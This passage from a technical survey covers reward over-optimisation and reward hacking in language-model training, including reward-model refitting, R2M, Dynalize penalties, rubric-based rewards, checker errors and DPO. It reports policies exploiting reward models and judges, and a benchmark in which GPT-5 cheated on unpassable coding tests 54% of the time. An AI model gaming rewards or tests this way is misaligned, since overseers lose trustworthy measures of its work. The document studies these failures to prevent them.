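The optimal policy after two rounds, with the reference moved to the first round's policy, is the same as the one from training once on the average of the two scores with half the β. If the scores don't change, moving the reference only weakens the penalty. If the second reward model makes different mistakes, the two rounds work like a small ensemble, even when the importance weights are all equal. Weakening the penalty in ordinary PPO improved its gold score, but not to the level of OCRM, so refitting the reward model may well have helped.

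The missing test is to refit the reward model with equal weights, keeping the moving reference and using several seeds. Until someone runs it, the results are better evidence for the procedure as a whole than for importance weighting in particular.

### Labels generated by a model

A language model can also label the latest policy's responses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) first run standard RLHF, then sample ten responses to each instruction from the trained policy. Another model groups responses that mean the same thing. If the largest group contains at least half of the responses, the method takes the highest-scoring response in that group as preferred and a random response from another group as rejected. Otherwise it skips the instruction. Lang, Huang and Li then refit the reward model on both the human and generated labels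 and train a new policy from the supervised model.

With a 7-billion-parameter policy and human labels, this raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model from 55.1% to 57.4%. With simulated labels, the gains on three benchmarks were 3 to 5 percentage points. Gains were slightly smaller for a variant that generates no labels and instead trains the reward model's features to keep what responses to the same instruction have in common.

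The simulated annotator judged only 59% of the generated labels correct. That was better than using the reward model's own ranking (56%) or asking the policy to choose (52%). If errors are random, a label that is right 59% of the time carries about 0.02 bits of information, compared with 0.16 for one that is right 73% of the time. About seven generated labels would then provide as much information as one of the more accurate labels.

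However, the errors are unlikely to be random. The method assumes that the most common answer is the best, which is plausible for a factual question but not after a policy has learned a bad habit. If eight of ten responses flatter the user, the largest group may well consist of flattery, and the new labels would reward it. Preferred responses also averaged 510 characters, against 449 for rejected ones, so the labels could strengthen a preference for length.

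Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the method and found that it did worse than PPO in three of four tests. On summaries with Pythia 1B, it averaged 57.1%, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points across seeds. They had no public code to work from and trained the method on fewer samples than PPO in the summarisation tests, so the comparison is not definitive.

*West-of-N* (2024) describes a simpler form of self-training, in which an existing preference model labels pairs of new responses and a new reward model learns from them. These pairs cover the responses the policy now writes, but their labels repeat the existing model's errors. Using a stronger language model as the labeler can add knowledge that the old preference data lacks, but it also adds that model's biases.

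### Comparing the three sources of labels

| Source | Cost | New information |
|---|---|---|
| People compare the latest responses | Human labour and a new training run in each round | Human judgements of responses unlike those in the old data |
| OCRM reweights old comparisons | About 52 minutes per refit on eight GPUs, against 169 minutes for each stage of PPO | None |
| A model compares the latest responses | Computation to sample and label responses | The labelling model's judgements, including its mistakes |

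Reweighting helps when the old data contain the relevant responses but the reward model is too simple to fit all of them at once. It cannot make up for missing evidence. In the length example, no weighting of comparisons between 100 and 150 words would show that 350 words is worse than 300. Reweighting also helps less when the reward model is flexible enough to fit all the old comparisons.

A labelling model can label new responses cheaply, but developers need human judgements to know whether those labels are right. Before paying for a full round of human labels, they could have people label about 400 pairs of responses from the latest policy. If the reward model's accuracy is around 70%, this sample would measure it with a standard error of roughly 2.3 percentage points. The same pairs would show how often the labelling model agrees with people.

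## What happens when the reward model changes during policy training?

If the reward model is retrained only between rounds, its scores stay fixed within each round, which can give the policy enough time to exploit a mistake thoroughly. Other methods change the scores during training, sometimes after every policy update. These methods can respond to a mistake sooner, but they need corrections as fast as the policy changes, and most of them use no new human judgements.

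### Training both models together

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a policy and a reward model at the same time on simulated robots and Atari games. While the policy acted in the simulator and learned from the reward model's current scores, people compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and the program refitted the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

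"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" made several design choices because its reward model changed during policy training. It used policy gradient methods, which work fairly well when the reward changes, and rescaled the scores to have a mean of 0 and a constant standard deviation. For the Atari games, it trained the reward model on clips of random play before policy training began, because a policy that starts with meaningless scores may learn bad habits it never loses. It then collected labels at a rate inversely proportional to the time elapsed, so each doubling of training time brought the same number of new labels.

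To test whether the later labels mattered, Christiano and colleagues also trained policies with labels gathered only at the start. In this comparison, a program that knew the true reward replaced the human raters and provided 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. The policies trained with only early labels did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. Because the labels were correct, the failure came from how the reward model generalised from early play to later play.

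The benefit is probably smaller for language models than this comparison suggests. A game-playing policy starts by acting at random, so its early clips show almost no skilled play. A fine-tuned language model already writes sensible responses, so early comparisons cover more of what it will write later. Ziegler and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, since continuous updates helped with summaries but made little difference to the style of stories.

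### R2M: a reward model that reads the policy's hidden states

Christiano and colleagues' reward model scored only the policy's behavior. Huang and colleagues' Real-Time Aligned Reward Model (R2M), presented at the ICML conference in 2026, also takes the policy's hidden states as input, which are the lists of numbers that the policy's network computes for each token it processes. The score becomes r(x, y, h), where h stands for the hidden states. Two policies compute different hidden states for the same text, so they can get different scores for identical responses.

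Some evidence suggests that h would be useful. Huang and colleagues sorted responses by hand into normal ones and ones that exploited the reward model, then measured how similar their hidden states were. The average similarity was 0.75 among normal responses, 0.67 among exploiting ones, and 0.45 between the two groups. Hidden states can therefore help detect exploitation, although the researchers could already identify it in these responses by reading them.

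In the chat experiments, the policy starts each training step by writing eight responses to each of 64 prompts. The reward model's language model condenses each response into a list of features called an embedding. An ordinary reward model would pass this embedding straight to its last layer, the scoring head. R2M first uses an attention module to combine the relevant parts of the policy's hidden states into a second embedding, and the scoring head then scores a weighted average of the two.

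The second embedding has no weight at the start of training, because the attention module is still untrained. With the settings for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3 policy, the embedding's weight reaches about 15% a quarter of the way through training and stays at 40% from just before the halfway point.

The policy is then updated using these scores, and the reward model is updated last. For each prompt, the program takes the highest-scored and lowest-scored responses and labels the higher one as preferred. It recomputes the scores with the updated policy's hidden states and applies the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Only the attention module and the scoring head change, so the update takes little enough compute to repeat at every step.

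Huang and colleagues added a second term, which makes up 30% of the loss, because the scores within a group tend to become nearly identical late in training. They intend it to widen the gaps between scores, but the formula first divides the scores by their spread, so doubling every gap leaves the term unchanged. The term mainly favours having one response score far above the rest, because that is when it is lowest.

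### How much did R2M help?

The main comparisons use RLOO, an algorithm whose baseline is the mean score of the other responses in the group. For chat, the table gives the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers. All the judges were language models.

| Training | Chat, LLaMA3 8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.9% | 42.3% |
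| RLOO with a fixed reward model | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Fixed reward model with extra training beforehand | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Scoring head updated, no hidden states | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states added, new parts never trained | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

R2M gave the best results on both tasks, and its chat responses were about 8% shorter than RLOO's. Updating only the scoring head made the summaries worse than leaving the reward model alone, so changing the reward model was not enough by itself. The content of the hidden states also mattered. When the researchers replaced them with random noise of the same mean and variance, the chat win rate was 25.4%.

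These controls do not show that the reward model needs to follow the policy as it changes. R2M might do as well with hidden states from a frozen copy of the starting policy, in which case the benefit would come from using a second network. The results tables also do not report the variation across repeated runs.

Huang and colleagues tested the reward model itself on 1,024 pairs from a public preference dataset. The ordinary reward model chose the preferred response 72.3% of the time, and R2M did so 78.6% of the time after training with the LLaMA3 policy. The improvement is substantial, but the pairs did not come from the optimised policy, so the test does not measure accuracy where over-optimisation occurs. They also derive a lower theoretical upper bound on scoring error for R2M than for an ordinary reward model, but this does not guarantee that R2M's error is smaller.

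### What can a reward model learn from its own scores?

R2M's labels come from the reward model's own ranking, so they can't show that the ranking is wrong. Suppose the reward model scores a flattering answer 0.1 points above a candid one, which means it predicts that 52% of people prefer the flattering answer. The program labels that answer as preferred, and the update widens the gap. If each update moves the gap by the full gradient of the loss, ten updates increase it to 2.3 and the predicted preference to 91%, although nobody has compared the two answers. If the candid answer had started 0.1 points ahead, the same process would have raised its predicted preference to 91% instead.

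Using only the highest- and lowest-scored responses makes the labels more reliable when the scoring errors are random. If quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, the higher-scored of two random responses is the better one 75% of the time. For the highest and lowest of eight, this rises to about 96%. The reward model could learn from these clearer cases and generalize to closer ones. But if it consistently overrates flattery, the highest-scored response is especially likely to be flattering.

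Huang and colleagues argue that the new information comes from the hidden states. This is plausible, because the policy is a different network with its own knowledge, and the attention module can learn which of the policy's features go with high scores. The noise control also supports their view.

But another test suggests that information is only part of the explanation. Without the Bradley-Terry loss, R2M no longer learned from preference pairs and only trained its scores to favour a clear winner. Its chat win rate was still 31.5%, a gain over RLOO about half as large as the full method's.

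Larger gaps in score could also have helped by strengthening the optimisation. RLOO doesn't divide the advantages by their spread, so if every gap doubles, every advantage doubles too and the KL penalty has half the relative weight. R2M's policies did move further from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that better scores allow larger changes without over-optimisation, but they don't report whether plain RLOO would have performed better with a weaker penalty. The larger gaps probably aren't the whole explanation, because R2M also raised the chat win rate from 29.5% to 35.6% with GRPO, which usually divides the advantages by their spread.

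### Dynalize: penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues take corrections from outside the reward model. In their method, Dynalize, the reward model stays frozen. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses along with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It describes each habit specifically enough for a judge to recognise it in a single response. The judge, a smaller language model, then checks every new response against the current list of penalties. The reward is

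reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

Each check adds at most one penalty, and only for a habit that the large model finds in responses to at least two prompts. A second pass rejects candidates that overlap with existing penalties. A penalty is removed from the list when none of the sampled responses trigger it. All of this runs in the background, so training does not wait for it.

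Suppose four responses to the same prompt score 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and the first two begin with an overused phrase. A penalty of 0.5 for the phrase lowers their rewards to 0.7 and 0.5 and the group's mean from 0.9 to 0.65. The first response's advantage falls from 0.3 to 0.05, while the third's rises from −0.1 to 0.15. But if all four responses used the phrase, every reward and the mean would fall by 0.5, so the advantages would stay the same. The penalty can therefore correct a habit only while some responses in the group still don't show it.

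The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on each of two tasks, clinical counselling and creative writing. The counselling benchmark rates simulated patient conversations from 1 to 6, and the writing benchmark rates stories from 0 to 100. "Late" is the average over the checkpoints tested between steps 150 and 200.

| Result | Reward model alone | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
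| Counselling, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling, late | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Creative writing, late | 56.0 | 60.8 |

When the policy was trained with the reward model alone, the reward model's score kept rising while both benchmarks declined. Stopping at the best counselling checkpoint would have avoided 0.30 points of the 0.45-point gap late in training. The penalties still gave a better result than early stopping, and did not require choosing when to stop.

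The habits became very common when nothing discouraged them. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Some habits also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model does not score. The share of reasoning traces in which the policy named the Reddit forum behind the writing prompts rose from 1% to 59%.

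About half of the late improvement in counselling came from one criterion, whether replies sound natural and avoid formulaic phrases. On the other four criteria, the policy trained with penalties averaged 3.89, compared with 3.60 for the policy trained with the reward model alone and 3.79 for that run's best checkpoint. The penalties therefore seem to have improved more than style. Two other language model judges rated the same conversations and found gaps of 0.46 and 0.64 points late in training.

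The evaluation, however, did not include psychologists, whose judgements the reward model had learned from. Each penalty partly replaces those judgements with a language model's assessment. For example, one penalty applies to replies that explain at length why an exercise works, though some psychologists might consider such explanations good practice. If the model that writes the penalties and the models that judge the benchmark have similar preferences, the benchmark would overstate the improvement.

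### Would correcting the reward model have been enough?

Developers could instead use Dynalize's list of exploits, with examples of each, to correct the reward model. Baldo and colleagues tested this on the counselling task. Each new training pair contained a preferred response that triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter, and a rejected response to the same prompt that triggered at least one penalty. They added about 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000 or so examples and trained a new reward model on the combined set.

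The new reward model's test accuracy was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original. During policy training against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. Adding penalties during training also helped with the new reward model.

Baldo and colleagues report that the habits in this run were mostly different from the earlier ones. New ones included abrupt one-word farewells and asking how an exercise had felt when the patient hadn't tried it yet. But several of the 15 new penalties closely resemble old ones, such as the penalties for asking several questions at once and for repeating the patient's words at length. The extra training data may therefore have left some of the original biases in place, along with others that the policy then exploited.

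The nearly constant test accuracy is unsurprising because an ordinary test set contains few responses like those of a heavily optimised policy. The experiment also covers only one correction, which used labels from a language model. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, several rounds of retraining reduced over-optimisation considerably, so one failed correction does not show that retraining is useless.

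### Other sources of corrections

In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) first train the policy with DPO on pairs that the reward model has ranked. They assume that this training has improved the policy, so they then retrain the reward model to prefer the new policy's responses to the old policy's, discarding pairs where the existing reward model strongly disagrees. They also mix in pairs from the first stage to keep the reward model from forgetting.

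An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with a reward model that was updated during training reached a length-controlled win rate of 54.1%, compared with 47.2% for repeated DPO with a fixed reward model. The updated reward model was also better for training a different policy, raising its win rate from 42.0% to 46.8%, so some of what it had learned applied beyond the policy that supplied its data.

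The assumption fails once the policy starts to over-optimise. In the earlier example of answer length, a policy whose answers grow from 300 words to 350 has become worse, but this method would label the longer answers as preferred. The filter would keep those labels because the old reward model also scores longer answers higher. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that over-optimisation may occur if the process continues indefinitely.

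*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) describes DIAL, a method that adapts the reward model using the original human labels and unlabelled responses from the current policy. DIAL adds a second output, called a critic, that learns to tell old responses from new ones by the internal features of the reward model's language model. Training then adjusts those features so that the two sets are harder to distinguish but the reward model still predicts the human choices in the old data. In a small test on when to refuse requests, a policy improved faster when DIAL adapted the reward model after every pass of PPO than when the reward model stayed fixed.

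This could prevent some exploits, but it could also hide them. If flattery is common in the new responses and rare in the old ones, a feature that detects flattery makes the two sets easy to distinguish, so training tends to remove that feature. The reward model can then neither reward nor penalise flattery. Wu and Choudhury warn that training can also match the features of good responses in one set to those of bad responses in the other.

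Tasks with checkable answers allow more reliable corrections to the reward model. *Cooper* (2025) describes updating a reward model alongside the policy on maths problems. The reward model is trained on pairs of responses, one that a rule has confirmed as correct and a version of it that a language model has altered to make it wrong. Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a critic that compares the model's own responses on open-ended tasks. During training, the developers keep updating this critic on tasks whose answers a program can verify, hoping that its judgement on open-ended tasks will improve too. It is uncertain whether this works for qualities such as tact, which have little to do with getting a checkable answer right.

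*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies joint training to a model that generates videos by gradually removing noise. The reward model scores the partly finished video in the generator's own compressed representation. The generator receives gradients directly through the reward model, so it can exploit the reward model's mistakes very quickly. With a fixed reward model and no other restraint, the videos began to blur after about 15 updates and had collapsed by update 100.

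CORE updates the reward model's scoring layers ten times for each update to the generator. The reward model learns to score good real videos above both generated videos and poor real videos. The poor real videos are included because a reward model trained only to separate real from generated videos could rely on small technical traces instead of quality. The generator has an incentive to raise its score only until it matches a real video's.

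| Method | What changes | Source of the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | The whole reward model | People compare recent behaviour |
| R2M | Attention module and scoring head | The reward model's own highest and lowest scores |
| Dynalize | A list of penalties | A language model reads recent responses |
| Mutual-Taught | The whole reward model, between policy updates | The newer policy's response counts as better |
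| DIAL | The reward model's features and scoring head | Old human labels and unlabelled new responses |
| Cooper | The reward model | Rule-checked correct answers and altered versions |
| Kimi K2 | The critic | Tasks with verifiable answers |
| CORE | The scoring layers | Good and poor real videos, and current generated ones |

### Scores from different steps are not comparable

When the reward model changes, the same response may score 2 at step 100 and 3 at step 200. A rising average may therefore reflect the new scoring rather than better responses. Huang and colleagues plot higher average rewards for R2M than for the fixed reward model and treat this as a sign of more effective training. But different reward models produced the two curves, so the gap between them is not evidence of better responses. The win rates are much better evidence of response quality.

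Christiano and colleagues' rescaling keeps the size of the updates steady, but it also holds the average reward near zero, so that average can no longer measure progress. With Dynalize, the total reward can fall simply because the list of penalties has grown. The underlying reward model is frozen, so its scores stay comparable, but in both experiments they kept rising while benchmark scores fell. A developer can compare checkpoints by scoring them all with the same saved reward model, but still needs new human judgements to check whether its scores are right.

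A change in the scores can also make PPO's value function out of date. Suppose it predicts a reward of 2, and an update to the reward model adds 1 to every score. The differences between scores stay the same, but every advantage is now about 1 too high, so training makes whatever responses the policy happens to sample more likely. If the value function served only as a baseline, these errors would average out over many samples, though they would still add noise. But PPO can also use the value function's predictions partway through a response to estimate advantages, and errors in those predictions can bias the update.

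Ackermann and colleagues reset the value function whenever they refitted their reward model. RLOO and GRPO don't need this reset because they calculate the baseline from the current scores, so any constant that refitting adds to the scores cancels out.

### The policy chooses the evidence

When a reward model is trained on the current policy's responses, its mistakes affect which responses it is trained on next. The policy produces more of any kind of response the reward model overrates, which gives a person or a reliable judge many chances to correct the score. But the policy stops producing the kinds it underrates, so those mistakes may never be found.

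Suppose 10% of the starting policy's responses admit uncertainty, and the reward model scores them 2 points too low. With a KL penalty weight of 0.5, the best policy multiplies their odds by exp(−4), which reduces their share to 0.2%. A batch of 512 responses would contain about one of them, compared with 51 at the start. Even perfect labels on new responses would then correct the mistake very slowly. Keeping the old comparisons in the training data and sampling some responses from earlier policies both help.

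The two models can also converge on the same error. In the flattery example, training on its own labels makes the reward model more confident that flattering answers are better, and the policy learns to produce more of them. Eventually every response in a group may be flattering. Differences in score then reflect only other qualities, so neither model receives a signal to correct the error. The policy earns high scores and the reward model predicts its own labels accurately, just as they would if training had succeeded.

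Su and colleagues give direct evidence that a changing reward model can fail badly. In one version, they kept updating the reward model but removed two restraints on the generator, the goal of only matching a real video's score and a term that kept its features close to those of real videos. At the lower of two learning rates, the average of six quality measures was 83.6 at step 300, above the pretrained model's 81.4, but fell to 73.4 by step 750. Most of the decline came from the videos becoming almost static, which lowered the motion measure from 89.7 to 19.4. At the higher learning rate, the average had fallen to 71.9 by step 450. With a fixed reward model, the average was 80.6 at step 500.

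The full method averaged 84.1 at step 600, only slightly better than the best checkpoint without the restraints, so the restraints mainly prevented or delayed the collapse. Both versions trained the reward model on real videos, but this good reference data did not keep the generator stable without limits on what it could gain from a high score.

Casper and colleagues describe a trade-off in how often to collect new human labels. Collecting them too often wastes information in the existing labels, and collecting them too rarely lets the policy reach responses that the reward model scores unreliably. They add that over-optimisation is hard to detect without labelled examples of the policy's current responses. Such labels are needed even more with self-updating reward models, because a policy and reward model that shared an error would still agree with each other. Fresh human labels can expose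 such an error if developers keep some of them out of the training data.

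## Do checkers, rubrics and direct preference methods avoid the problem?

Developers can avoid using a separate preference reward model by checking answers with a program, having a language model apply a list of criteria called a rubric, or training the policy directly on human comparisons. A program normally gives the same prompt and response the same score, a language model's score can vary from run to run, and the scores implied by direct preference training change with every update to the policy. With all three methods, response quality can still fall while the training objective improves.

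### Programs that check answers

A checking program applies a fixed rule instead of extrapolating from preference data, so an unfamiliar style of answer won't necessarily make it less reliable. Baldo and colleagues write that verifiable rewards allow much longer optimisation than preference reward models do.

The rule can still be too narrow. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that checkers score only the final answer and not the steps that led to it, so a lucky guess with an invented derivation gets the same reward as a sound proof. Tests of code have a similar weakness. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives language models coding tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass, so any model that passes has cheated. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, even though the researchers had written the prompts to discourage it. The benchmark measures finished models, so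 it doesn't show how much of the cheating came from training against tests.

A checker's mistakes can also become more common during training even though its rule never changes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) calls wrong responses that pass the check "accepted errors", and works out when training against an imperfect checker raises the reward while lowering correctness. Suppose 20% of a policy's answers to a prompt are correct, 70% are accepted errors and the checker rejects the other 10%. The average reward is 0.9, so correct answers and accepted errors both have an advantage of 0.1. But the policy produces accepted errors 3.5 times as often, so a simple gradient update reinforces them 3.5 times as strongly.

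| Kind of answer | Before the update | After one update |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 19.5% |
| Accepted error | 70% | 71.8% |
| Rejected | 10% | 8.7% |

The ideal policy under a KL penalty would instead multiply the probabilities of correct answers and accepted errors by the same factor, so their ratio would stay at 2 to 7 and the share of correct answers would rise slightly, to at most 22%. Accepted errors would remain more common only because they were more common in the starting model.

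Researchers disagree about whether real training is robust to checkers' errors or amplifies them, and *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites work on both sides. In its own experiments, exploitation increased when an error was shared by more prompts, but this effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. A real policy shares its parameters across prompts, so a shortcut that is rewarded on one prompt can become more likely on others. Whether exploitation rose or fell also depended on the size of the training steps, so neither view is right in every case.

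Measuring the damage from a flawed checker requires knowing the true reward of every response. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used tasks where a program could calculate this exactly, and compared policies trained on the true reward with policies trained on deliberately degraded checkers. Training on one degraded checker reduced the true reward in every repeated run, significantly in most. A second degraded checker, which was also too lenient, did more damage.

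### Rubrics as rewards

Many tasks have no answer that a program can check. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, addressed this by writing a separate rubric for each prompt. A language model read a reference answer and listed 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version of the method, a second language model, the judge, decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is

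reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If a rubric has one of each and a response meets all but the optional one, the reward is (1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.85. A program that checks one answer is a rubric with a single criterion. In the other version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10.

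Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train one 7-billion-parameter policy on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 science prompts. An overall rating based on a rubric for each prompt worked best. Compared with a judge that rated responses without a rubric, it improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A generic rubric worked less well because it left out what each question required.

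However, the HealthBench gain may come partly from responses that GPT-4o-mini scores higher but that are no better, because the same model supplied the rewards and graded the trained policies. This is less of a concern for the science test, which has known answers.

### How policies exploit rubrics

A rubric fixes the criteria, but the judge still has to interpret them. To test how much the judge matters, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter policies on medical and science rubrics in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, three frontier models from different companies graded the policy's responses to 300 test prompts against the same rubrics.

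The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint. They counted the judge's decision as wrong if all three frontier models rejected it.

| Training judge | Wrong new credits, medical | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

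The share of wrong credits rose with the weaker judge but not with the stronger one, so it is unlikely that the share rose only because the policy had already met the easier criteria. HealthBench scores also support the researchers' interpretation. With the weaker judge, the medical policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept nearly all of its gain. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in wrong credits with the weaker judge.

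The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, when it implied something the criterion required it to state, or when it only covered the right general topic.

Applying a rubric correctly does not help if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the stronger judge to its starting model. The three frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the starting model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

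This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. The policy could therefore raise its score by adding material. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could be wrong or too long. Baldo and colleagues similarly argue that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, so they keep a preference reward model and add penalties to it.

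The size of the reversal partly depends on how Mahmoud and colleagues instructed the judging models. They told the models judging without rubrics to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. These standards are reasonable, but they count against the kind of response that the rubrics encouraged. Each set-up also had only one training run, and no people judged the final policies.

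The researchers also found a way to choose a stopping point for training without paying for frontier judges. They gave the policy the rubric, sampled responses and measured how much less likely the policy was to write them without the rubric. This difference shrank as the policy learned to meet the criteria without seeing them. It reached its minimum within 100 steps of when the frontier models' scores peaked, whereas the weaker training judge's score kept rising almost to the end.

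### Changing the rubric during training

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rubric Dropout* that a fixed rubric is easy to exploit because it rewards the same shortcut at every step. For example, if a bulleted summary always earns credit for good organisation, the policy learns to write one whatever the question. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a gold judge. On medical questions, the gold judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

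Their remedy leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step. All 16 responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are comparable, but an identical response could get a different score at the next step. The table shows gold scores without this method and with it removing about half of the criteria.

| Gold score, 8-billion-parameter policy | Full rubric | About half removed |
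|---|---|---|
| Medical, best checkpoint | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Medical, average of steps 400 to 600 | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science, best checkpoint | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Science, average of steps 400 to 600 | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. On medical questions, training with the full rubric and stopping at the best checkpoint would have worked about as well. Removing 60% of the criteria led to a score of 27.7% late in training, worse than removing none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

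Most settings had only one training run, so the smaller gains are uncertain. Yang and colleagues repeated one of the dropout runs, for a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions. The first run averaged 26.2% late in training and the second 23.1%, while the policy trained on the full rubric scored 23.2%, so the 3-point gain did not recur. The 7-point gain on science is more convincing because it is much larger than the difference between these two runs.

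It is also unclear why dropout works. Before GRPO rescales the advantages, randomly dropping criteria shrinks every response's expected advantage by the same proportion, so on average the policy still learns to satisfy the full rubric. Yang and colleagues suggest that the added noise slows learning most for responses that depend on a single criterion, but they present this as an intuition. Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If three criteria reward the same habit and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%, and in most comparisons it also gave higher gold scores.

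### Why a judge can change its verdict

A language model judge writes its verdict one token at a time, usually by sampling from its probabilities. If it gives "A" a 70% chance and "B" a 30% chance, repeated runs on the same pair of responses will produce both verdicts. If it reasons before giving its verdict, a different sentence early in the reasoning can also change the verdict.

Developers can set the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero so that the judge always takes the most probable token. Small differences between runs can remain. According to an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy they are. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. When two tokens are almost equally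 probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the judge picks.

Estimates of the problem's size vary widely. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict, but for half of the pairs the figure was about 5% or less. The test used pairs of similar quality and shuffled the order of the responses, so some changes came from a preference for whichever response appeared first. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times on pairs of conversations. The most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

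Judges seem to be steadier when they apply specific criteria. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) ran a rubric judge ten times on each of ten responses, and the judge's verdicts on individual criteria agreed at a rate of 0.983. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges gave each whole response a single rating, and even the best judge's repeated ratings disagreed about a quarter of the time. These studies used different models and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive.

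Random errors affect training through the advantage. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) writes each observed score as the true reward plus an error. GRPO then uses

observed advantage = true advantage + (this response's error − the group's mean error)

Suppose the errors are normally distributed and the group is large. For a response whose true reward is one standard deviation above the mean, the advantage has the right sign 98% of the time if the errors are half as spread out as the true rewards, 84% if they are equally spread out and 69% if they are twice as spread out.

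A judge's random error slows learning, but a policy can't easily exploit it because it changes with each run and averages out over many samples. By contrast, a frozen reward model that overrates a response does so every time, so training can reinforce that response repeatedly. If the judge and rubric stay the same, the judge's average score for a response is also constant, and the policy can exploit only the judge's lasting biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reliably produced reward hacking by adding known biases to a judge.

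Running the same judge repeatedly therefore reduces noise but not bias. Different judges may have different biases. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with each of five judges and got substantially different results. Simply averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best single judge. They got better results by giving confident judges more weight and leaving out responses on which the judges strongly disagreed.

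### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses existing comparisons and samples no new responses during training. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π*, and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when comparing two responses. DPO then puts the policy it is training, π, in place of π*. This gives each response an implicit reward:

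implicit reward = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Training applies the usual Bradley-Terry loss to the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' implicit rewards. The policy therefore acts as its own reward model, and every update that changes a response's probability also changes its implicit reward. In this example, β is 0.1 and the data contain one fixed comparison.

| Stage | Preferred response, π/π_ref | Rejected response, π/π_ref | Implicit rewards | Predicted preference |
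|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 50% |
| Later | 2 | 0.5 | 0.07 and −0.07 | 53% |
| Later still | 0.5 | 0.01 | −0.07 and −0.46 | 60% |

The loss is lowest in the last row, although the preferred response is now only half as likely as at the start. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can keep falling while both become less likely. The probability they lose must go to other responses, and the data may contain no judgements of those.

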